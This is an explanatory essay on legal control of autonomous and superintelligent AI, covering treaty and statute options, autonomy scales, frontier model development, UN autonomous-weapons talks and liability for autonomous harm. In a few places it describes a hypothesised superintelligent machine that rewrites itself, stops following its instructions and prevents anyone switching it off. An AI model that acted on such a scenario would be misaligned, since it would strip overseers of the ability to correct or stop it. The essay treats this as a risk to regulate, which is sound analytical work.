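# Legal control over building and using autonomous and superintelligent AI, before and after it surpasses human intelligence

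## The question and the kinds of law that could answer it

Legal control of advanced AI covers the treaties, statutes and other rules that determine who may build and use autonomous systems, and on what terms. An autonomous system is one that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. Many such systems already exist. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, does not exist yet, and lawmakers who have tried to define it disagree. In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2016), the Canadian lawyers J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel asked what controls, if any, should apply to producing and using partially or fully autonomous machines, before and after those machines become superintelligent, and considered five answers.

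- States could prohibit the creation of fully autonomous superintelligent machines, as some were then thinking of doing with autonomous weapons.
- All the members of the United Nations could do the research together, on the pattern of the International Space Station or the Human Genome Project.
- An international authority could license public and private developers, treating superintelligence as the common heritage of mankind, for peaceful purposes only.
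- Programmers could write values into the software, starting with the first two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics (do not harm humans, obey them) and the norms of the human-rights treaties.
- The builders could confine the first superintelligent machine to an isolated computer.

The distinction between "before" and "after" matters because the Castels expected machines with roughly human intelligence to rewrite their own software repeatedly, at computer speed, with each version better at rewriting than the last. Eventually the machines would no longer follow their original instructions and could stop anyone who tried to switch them off. Until then, the law can address engineers, companies, armies and governments, but afterwards it might have nobody it could compel. Castel and Castel therefore wanted the controls settled long before anyone succeeded in building such machines.

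The Castels found little to build on. A European research project on robot law had concluded in 2014 that robotics was too broad a field for one general statute, and they inferred that civilian work on general machine intelligence could proceed unimpeded. Apart from Nick Bostrom, a few institutes and some well-known individuals, hardly anyone seemed worried. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, similarly complained that existing AI rules covered consumer safety, cybersecurity, data protection and privacy but did not address the threat to humanity's existence.

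### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees. Cruise control only holds a car's speed. A more advanced system steers and brakes on the motorway, then prompts the driver to take over when conditions get difficult. A fully autonomous car would need no driver on any road in any weather. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) extends this scale from vehicles to artificial agents in general, with levels from L0 (a hard-coded task) to L5 (full autonomy in all conditions). At L3, the agent decides when to hand control back.

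The armed drone is a military counterpart. A pilot flies a Reaper by remote control and decides when it fires. If software flies the route and picks out targets but waits for a human to approve each shot, the drone is partly autonomous. If the software can fire without waiting for approval, the drone is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated it selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

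A statute against "fully autonomous" machines that did not define the term could cover an air-defence battery already in service, or nothing at all, because the term is used in different senses. The Castels wrote that fully autonomous lethal weapons already existed in 2016, and that these posed no existential risk because their programming confined them to certain tasks. Such weapons would sit near the bottom of the scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which runs from a single automated task (A.1) to every task without oversight or control (A.5). An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a terminal, that let it act as well as answer. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), no fully autonomous AI agent is yet in operation.

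None of these scales measures intelligence. A landmine is autonomous, since it explodes without anyone's approval, but it isn't intelligent and can't distinguish a soldier from a child. A chess program that can beat any living grandmaster does nothing more until someone gives it another position.

Lawmakers can regulate autonomy separately from capability, because autonomy is partly a choice that developers make. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the same model, with the same abilities, receives the same request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) at five levels of autonomy, which differ in how much the user has to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets a rule for organisations that an assessment of what a system can do should inform, but not determine, how much autonomy they allow it. A law could likewise permit a very able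 model while forbidding its owner to let it act unsupervised. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people give up more control with each increase in autonomy, which supports a limit of this kind.

*Defining AI Agents* notes that most tests of an agent's autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a regulator would have few ways to measure autonomy by itself. The deeper difficulty, which the Castels feared, is that a limit on autonomy works only as long as the system stays within it, and the superintelligent machine they describe takes autonomy that nobody granted it.

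### How a company builds a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers build one in several stages, and the law can regulate each stage.

The developer first needs very large numbers of specialised chips, wired together in data centres that can draw as much power as a city. Few companies design such chips, fewer can manufacture them, and data centres of that size are hard to hide. A state can control who buys the chips or require data centre owners to report what they run.

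The developer then gathers data (text, code, images and recordings), much of it from the internet and books. Copyright and privacy law already apply to this copying.

Training turns the data into a model, which starts as a very long list of random numbers called weights. Software feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds reward the model for giving answers that people prefer and for completing tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this whole process, counted in FLOP. Because developers can estimate it before they start, legislators can set a compute threshold, an amount above which a duty or a prohibition applies, and require a permit before training begins.

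Training leaves the developer with a file of weights that is very expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. Once someone steals the file or the developer publishes it, no court order will bring back every copy. Rules on security and publication therefore have to take effect before the file leaves the developer's control.

Deployment comes last. The company runs the weights on its servers and connects them to tools, which turns the model into an agent. This use often begins inside the company, before any public release. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models speeding up the company's research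 were unreleased and had finished training between July and October 2026. A law whose duties began at public release would not have covered that use.

One of the Castels' doubts applies to some of these stages better than others. They thought a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce because practically any engineer with a personal computer could work on such a weapon in secret. That is a fair worry about software for a small drone, or about someone adapting weights that are already public, but it fits badly with the training of a frontier model, which nobody does on a personal computer.

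### Seven kinds of instrument, and whom each one binds

Whether a rule on AI is binding, on whom, and by what means depends on the kind of instrument that contains it.

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds only those that consent to it. The Statute of the International Criminal Court, in force since 2002, allows the court to try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States, China and Russia have not ratified it, so, as Castel and Castel point out, it does not bind them. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most frontier developers work. No police force enforces treaties. When a state breaks one, the other parties can protest, impose sanctions or stop meeting their own obligations.

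A statute binds everyone in the legislature's jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, and courts enforce it with fines or prison. For example, a 2015 Nevada statute, still in force, forbids people to arm civil drones. Treaties also usually bind individuals through statutes. Canada passed its Crimes Against Humanity and War Crimes Act in 2000 to give the Statute of the International Criminal Court effect in Canadian law. But a statute mostly applies only within the legislature's borders, and a later legislature can repeal it.

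A licensing law instead forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it in advance. In the United States, a power company may not run a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under a statute in force since 1954. The holder must follow the licence's conditions, and the regulator can suspend the licence without proving harm.

Export controls bind sellers much more effectively than foreign buyers who pass the goods on. United States restrictions on advanced AI chips, tightened again in 2026, limit what Nvidia may ship and to whom. In late November Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a report in The Verge collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The same collection includes a report that Nvidia chips not approved for export to China had been found in at least two Chinese data centres.

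Liability law makes whoever causes a legally recognised harm pay for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make people careful beforehand. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors, and by late November 2026 payments had begun, at roughly $2,200 per work according to AI Forecast Ledger. Liability is "binding" in the sense that a court can take the defendant's money, so it depends on the defendant still having money and a claimant being in a position to sue.

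A contract binds only its parties, and only to what they agreed. The terms of METR's access to Anthropic show how such private agreements can shape what the public learns. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Outsiders are not parties to the agreement, so they have no right under it to see that evidence.

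A voluntary undertaking does not ordinarily bind the company that makes it. After a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and the company announced that six people from METR would be able to enter its offices and talk to its researchers much as its own employees do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) observes that such access depends on company policy, which a company can change. Still, a company that tells customers or investors one thing and does another may face a claim for deception, which is relevant to Anthropic because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But that claim would penalize the false statement and would not oblige the company to keep giving METR access.

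### How near the line is

In 2016 the Castels considered the possibility of superintelligent machines by the end of the century. They called the probability relatively remote and acknowledged that nuclear weapons and climate change might deserve attention first. By November 2026 some forecasters were debating whether such machines would arrive in 2027.

The best measured indicator comes from METR's work at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic keeps an index that combines its models' scores on many benchmarks, and since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, a figure it called uncertain, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is a worrying result for regulation by compute threshold alone, because a threshold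 would not have detected the change. But METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR mostly found people working faster with AI assistants, rather than the machines rewriting themselves that the Castels imagined.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the weaknesses that METR itself listed in the indicator. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. However, the index could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

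In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could not have both. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be close to superintelligence as the Castels understood it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the pace they now infer from METR's report. That is probably partly alarming news about AI and partly a reason to distrust the model.

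Others expect slower progress. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Mother Jones found in November that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expected the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. The sharpest dissent, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the evidence. It sets the benchmarks aside and examines what OpenAI and Google have published about AI at work on their own research, including OpenAI figures from November 2026. At an 80% success rate, the models managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolation from benchmarks had implied tasks more than thirty times as long. Naam concedes that seven doublings would close even a hundredfold gap, but he argues that the doublings inside OpenAI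 are coming much more slowly than the forecasts require.

Naam's data seem the better guide to what AI can do in a real laboratory today, since they come from real work. They are less useful for predicting next year, because sceptical forecasts have a poor record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

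Lifland and colleagues say their dates hold only if nobody deliberately slows development. Zvi likewise expects longer timelines if companies or governments limit the pace, so the forecasts that lawmakers consult depend partly on what lawmakers are expected to do.

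## Autonomous weapons and the requirement of human control

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, longer than any other kind of autonomous AI. They have had to work out what it means for a law to require that a human stay in control of a machine. They have agreed on part of an answer, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop it, without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

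### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most official definitions, including the one in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, rest on two functions, selecting and engaging targets. Engaging a target means attacking it, but selecting is harder to define. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. The usual assumption is that operators choose a category, such as enemy tanks, and give the weapon a profile of it, and the weapon then finds individual objects that match. If so, a human always does some of the selecting.

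In September 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty in force since 1983, agreed on a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. They reached it in the Convention's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). In a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. He says it covers a weapon if the people planning the attack have chosen only a category of target and the system determines which members of it to attack. It excludes a weapon if those people have determined the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation.

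Three weapons show how this works.

The Phalanx gun has defended warships against missiles since 1980. Once the crew switches it on, the gun searches for incoming objects, evaluates the threat, tracks it and fires without operator input. Britain argued in 2018 that Phalanx only detects targets according to its controller's parameters and does not select them by its own reasoning. That argument seems to fail under the 2026 definition, because the gun picks individual missiles out of a category and its defensive purpose is irrelevant. More than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted Phalanx, which helps explain why the main treaty proposals would forbid only some autonomous weapons.

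The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small explosive aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target. It detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and dives on a match without human confirmation. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon because the operator chooses the category of target and the area but not the specific radar. A missile fired at a radar the operator has already identified is not an autonomous weapon, even if it homes in on the same kind of signal.

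The third weapon is a small drone that a pilot steers towards a tank by radio until jamming cuts the link. If the pilot had already marked that tank and the software only keeps the drone on course, a human selected the target, and the US directive would call the drone semi-autonomous. If the software looks for anything that resembles a tank, the drone is an autonomous weapon. A drone that can do both is hard to classify under the new definition. The chair's emphasis on capability would cover it even on flights where the link held, but the exclusion for targets that people have already chosen is a reason to leave it out. Someone examining the wreckage might not be able to tell which mode the pilot had used.

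The definition also leaves out software that only recommends targets. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to suggest whom or what to strike. A human still decides whether to strike, although Sari notes that this role may shrink to confirming what the software proposes. An army could therefore comply with a treaty on autonomous weapons and still leave much of the judgement to software.

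### What existing law requires

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in force since 1978. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though customary law binds them to many of the same rules.

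- Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Soldiers who are surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, are protected too.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the means and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

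Article 36 of the protocol applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must then determine whether the law would forbid using the weapon in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the result. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own military regulations.

This procedure suits a rifle, which stays the same after the review. But the target-recognition software in an autonomous weapon may change every time engineers retrain it, and somebody has to decide how large a change calls for a new review. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, would have had states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The experts did not settle the point. At a preparatory meeting a week after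 they finished, France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The United States also said that the group needed more time on when and how to review them.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy the mobile air-defence radars in a valley before its aircraft cross, and it has a munition that works like the Harpy.

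Government lawyers reviewed the munition before the army bought it. They asked how reliably its sensor distinguishes military radar from civilian radar, and they approved it for open country but not for cities.

On the day of the attack, the commander must judge whether it meets the requirement of distinction. A radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles is a military objective, so this category of target is lawful. The commander must also find out what else in the valley emits a similar signal and keep any civilian airfield out of the search area.

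Proportionality is harder to assess because the commander does not know which radar the munition will hit or where that radar will be. At best, the commander can imagine a strike at the worst plausible location in the area, at the worst moment of the search, and ask whether the civilian harm would be excessive. If it would be, the commander must shrink the area, shorten the search or use another weapon. This estimate is manageable for a twenty-minute search over an empty ridge, but it is little more than a guess for an eight-hour search over a town.

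Fifteen minutes after the commander launches the munition, the crew of one radar drives it into a schoolyard and switches it on. The munition correctly matches the radar's signal, but its sensor does not detect the school, and no human has weighed this particular strike. If an operator has a camera picture and a working link, the operator must call off the attack once the danger to the school is apparent. Without a link, nobody can call it off, so the time limit the commander set before launch has to substitute for a later human decision.

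Lawyers disagree about whether the commander had finished verifying the target before launching the munition. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the operator must complete verification before launch. In practice, the commander could then launch only if satisfied in advance about anything the munition might find. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, so it continues until someone or something has identified that object. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and picking out the individual object. In the valley, the commander characterised the target in law by classing such radars as military objectives, and the munition picked out the individual radar.

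Sari's reading describes the weapon more accurately, but a proportionality assessment has to follow verification, so if verification is unfinished at launch, the proportionality assessment is too. The ICRC's position avoids this problem but forbids many of the long searches over wide areas for which armies would want such a weapon.

### Three standards of human control

Campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) highlights four components of control in the draft the experts were then considering. A responsible chain of command would ensure that a human could assess whether an attack is lawful. Operators would limit the types of target and the time, space, scale and number of engagements. Only a human could change the target and mission parameters. Someone would be able to deactivate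 the weapon. The coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people.

The American standard is looser. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level may vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander can exercise the judgement before launch by choosing the weapon, target category and area. The directive does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must approve most new ones before development and again before fielding, with an exception for supervised defensive systems such as the ship's gun. The directive is an internal order that the department can rewrite by itself, although a 2023 statute requires it to notify Congress of changes within 30 days.

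The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons, including those whose effects people cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also called for a ban on systems designed or used to target humans directly, and for a rule limiting the others to targets that are military objectives by nature. A tank would qualify, but a house in which soldiers have set up a machine gun would not, since it is a military objective only because of its use.

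| Standard and status | Ship's gun against missiles | Munition that hunts radars | Drone that hunts soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as Stop Killer Robots proposes it | Allowed if the crew supervises it and can switch it off | Allowed within tight limits on area and time | Forbidden |
| Appropriate human judgment (US policy, 2023 text) | Allowed, normally without senior review | Allowed after senior review | Allowed after senior review |
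| ICRC scheme (proposed) | Allowed | Allowed within limits, if its effects are predictable | Forbidden |

The standards differ most over weapons that target people. A radar remains a military objective whatever its crew does, but a soldier can become unlawful to attack within seconds by dropping a rifle and raising both hands, so a weapon would have to recognise the gesture. It is uncertain whether anyone has already used such a weapon. A United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions with a "fire, forget and find" capability hunted retreating forces in Libya in 2020, but Sari notes that the panel's account does not establish how much of the target selection the munitions did themselves. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree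 to more talks*.

### Whether existing law is enough

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law already applied fully to these weapons, that he saw no convincing argument for more restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. There is a serious case for this position because, under the rules of distinction and proportionality, the lawfulness of an attack depends on its target and expected effects, whatever the technology. A munition that hits only radars may well endanger fewer civilians than an artillery barrage on the same area, and Russia claimed humanitarian advantages of this kind. A detailed treaty might forbid the more accurate weapon or become outdated as the technology changes. India warned at the same meeting against stigmatising new technologies.

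Supporters of a treaty accept that the existing rules apply, but object that they do not specify how long before a strike a human may make the required judgements, or how little that person may know about the actual target. The dispute between Sari and the ICRC suggests that the rules do leave this open. Article 36 reviews will not settle the matter, because each state conducts its own, and Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Humanitarian law also does not forbid a machine to kill an enemy soldier who is still fighting, so a new rule would be needed to prohibit this for those who think it wrong in itself.

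The case for new law is therefore strong for weapons that target people or search a wide area for a long time, but weak for a gun that shoots down missiles. Even so, a treaty could add very little. The experts' December 2025 draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, which already prohibits using them. The main things a treaty could add are specific limits on targets, area and duration, and a requirement that someone can stop the weapon.

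### The talks from 2014 to September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and consists of a short framework treaty and separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines and blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add another protocol. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on these weapons. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding.

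The United States meanwhile promoted a legally non-binding alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states pledge, among other things, to conduct legal reviews of military AI systems, train the people who use them, and be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways.

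The experts adopted their elements, a non-binding text, on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Under the text, complying with the law requires "control and human judgment", in the words of the American and Turkish delegates. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to qualify both nouns. Read literally, the phrase could allow control by software, though France understood the text to mean that humans exercise the control.

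The text became weaker in the last week of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the United States wanted flexibility in the passages on human judgement.

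The December draft would have had states ensure that a system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. France listed limits of this kind among the elements missing from the September text. The gap matters well beyond weapons, because such a limit comes closer than anything else in these talks to addressing the Castels' fear of machines that stop following their original instructions. Governments could not agree on it even for weapons that today do little more than match signals to a profile.

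Some governments also read the agreement more narrowly than others. Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the text only restates states' existing obligations, that the text does not require constant direct human control, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

### The vote, the Review Conference and the consensus rule

The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but they do not bind states. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to separate talks in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a stronger resolution that called for negotiations, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*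 (2026). The United States and Israel joined the three earlier opponents.

In December 2025, by a closer vote of 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine. Voting against the resolution did not necessarily mean rejecting its principle, since the American, British and French governments had each earlier declared that humans would keep control of nuclear launches.

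The parties to the weapons convention met for their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating rules. The United States had said in September that the legal and technical work would take several more years and that states should exchange information voluntarily on how they apply existing law. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

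China took a less definite position. In September its delegate supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2018 working paper, China had defined lethal autonomous weapons as only those that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn and expand their own capabilities. A ban based on that definition would not cover any of the three weapons described above.

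The convention works by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties could block the seven states' proposal. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks to resist stricter limits. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

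The conference ended early on 21 November. According to Anews, its mandate requires the expert group to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and then recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains possible. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. The result is much closer to what the United States asked for in September than to what the seven states proposed.

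Requiring consensus is meant to keep the major powers in the process. Japan and South Korea both argued for keeping them in, because rules that bind only states without autonomous weapons would protect few people. But consensus also lets the states with the most to lose from a rule prevent negotiations on it from starting.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) sets out another route for the supporters. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference open to all states must follow. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 70 parties had declared support for negotiations. That exceeds the required majority, but a government that has declared support may still hesitate to call a conference against the wishes of the United States and Russia.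 A state could also veto the protocol at the conference, because Article 8 requires protocols to be adopted in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus. A group of states could avoid that by negotiating a separate treaty under its own rules, but the United States and Russia could stay out of it.

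## Who is responsible for harm done by an autonomous system

When rules on human control fail to prevent harm, or no such rules exist, courts have to decide who is responsible. Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible for harm done by an autonomous system. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

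### The argument for a gap

The argument runs roughly as follows.

- The machine cannot answer for the harm, because it has no guilty mind and punishment would mean nothing to it.
- No human intended the harm. Since the machine learned its behaviour, or acted in circumstances nobody expected, no human could have predicted it either.
- It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they intended, or could have predicted and controlled.
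- Therefore nobody is responsible.

The first premise is largely true of present systems. A court could order a company to delete a model, but that would protect the public rather than punish the model. Treating the AI as a legal person would not help a victim much either, unless the AI had money to pay damages.

The second premise conflates intention with prediction. Often nobody intended the harm, but whether anyone could have predicted it depends on how exact the prediction has to be. A keeper who leaves a tiger's cage open can foresee that the tiger may bite someone without knowing whom. A company that runs weakly supervised agents with strong hacking skills is in much the same position. The premise is more convincing for a new kind of misbehaviour, but each published incident makes it harder to claim that nobody in the field had seen it before.

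The third premise is wrong as a description of the law outside serious crime. Employers must pay for harm their employees carelessly cause, even when the employers did nothing wrong, and in many countries the tiger's keeper must pay without proof of carelessness. Sparrow could accept all this, because he was asking who deserves blame for deaths in war, and compensation does not settle that. The gap is therefore real but much narrower than the argument implies, and it lies mainly in criminal law, where a conviction for a serious offence usually requires a guilty mind.

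### The programmer, the operator and the commander

Article 25 of the Statute of the International Criminal Court allows the court to try only human beings, so it cannot try a weapon or the company that made it, although some national courts can convict companies. Under Article 30, the prosecutor must normally prove intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have read this kind of knowledge as virtual certainty. Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is generally not enough.

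Take the radar-hunting munition from the valley, which followed a radar into a schoolyard, and suppose that it killed children there.

The programmer wrote the signal-matching software years earlier. If the programmer had deliberately added the signals of civilian airports to the target library so that the army would attack those airports, a prosecutor could argue that this was participation in a war crime. The prosecutor would still have to connect work done in peacetime to a later armed conflict. A programmer who tested the software too little was careless, but such carelessness is not a war crime under the Statute.

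The operator launched the munition at military radars and did not know about the school, so the operator did not intend to attack civilians. The case would look very different if the operator had seen the children on a camera, had a working link to the munition, and let it continue.

To convict the commander for ordering the attack, the prosecutor must again prove intent and knowledge. The prosecutor might be able to prove both if the commander sent the munition over a crowded town knowing from earlier flights that it would almost certainly kill civilians on a clearly excessive scale.

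Article 28 makes military commanders responsible for crimes they should have known about, committed by forces under their effective control. The commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or to have the offenders punished. The rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A munition cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind, and the human operator in this example did not commit one either. States could amend Article 28 to cover machines, but seven-eighths of the court's members would have to ratify the change.

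An artillery officer who carelessly shells a school also commits no war crime under the Statute, so the gap existed before autonomous weapons. Such weapons may widen it, because more of the deaths will result from software errors and fewer from decisions about particular targets.

Other courts can punish some reckless conduct. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its Galić judgment of 2003 that "wilfully" includes recklessly. A national court might also convict a careless soldier of manslaughter or neglect of duty.

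### When a state is responsible

State responsibility avoids much of this difficulty because it does not generally depend on anyone's guilty mind. A state is responsible for conduct that the law attributes to it and that breaches its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001 in articles that are not a treaty but largely reflect customary law. Under those rules, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The strike on the school is therefore attributable to the state whether or not any individual is guilty. If the strike broke humanitarian law, the state owes reparation.

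The actions of private companies are harder to attribute to a state. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, and had helped to select their targets. The court held the United States responsible for its own actions but not for the contras' abuses, because the United States did not have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

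Under that test, a government that directed an AI company, through an intelligence service, to break into a particular foreign network would be responsible for what the company's agents did in that operation. Buying the company's models or subsidising its data centres would not be enough. In the Tadić case of 1999, the Yugoslav tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for attributing conduct to states.

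States also have a duty of due diligence to take reasonable steps against certain serious harms from their territory that they know about or should know about. A state can breach this duty even if the harmful act is not attributable to it. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known of them and gave no warning. In 2007 the court did not attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia but found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent it.

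Due diligence is probably the more useful doctrine for AI, since companies rather than governments build most frontier models. After the incidents of 2026, a government with frontier developers on its territory could hardly claim not to have known that their agents might enter foreign systems. But states disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace, and a victim state may have no court to go to. The United States, for example, withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua dispute.

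### What a victim must prove in a civil claim

Civil law offers several routes to compensation, and they differ mostly in what the victim has to prove.

| Basis of the claim | The victim must prove | The victim need not prove | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and damage | Intent | The defendant took reasonable care, or could not have foreseen the harm |
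| Product liability under the revised EU directive | A defect, causation and a kind of damage that the directive covers | Carelessness | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | That the defendant carried on such an activity and that it caused the harm | Carelessness or a defect | The activity is not abnormally dangerous |

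Negligence is the most widely available claim and often the hardest to prove against an AI developer. The victim has to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and the evidence is usually in the defendant's files.

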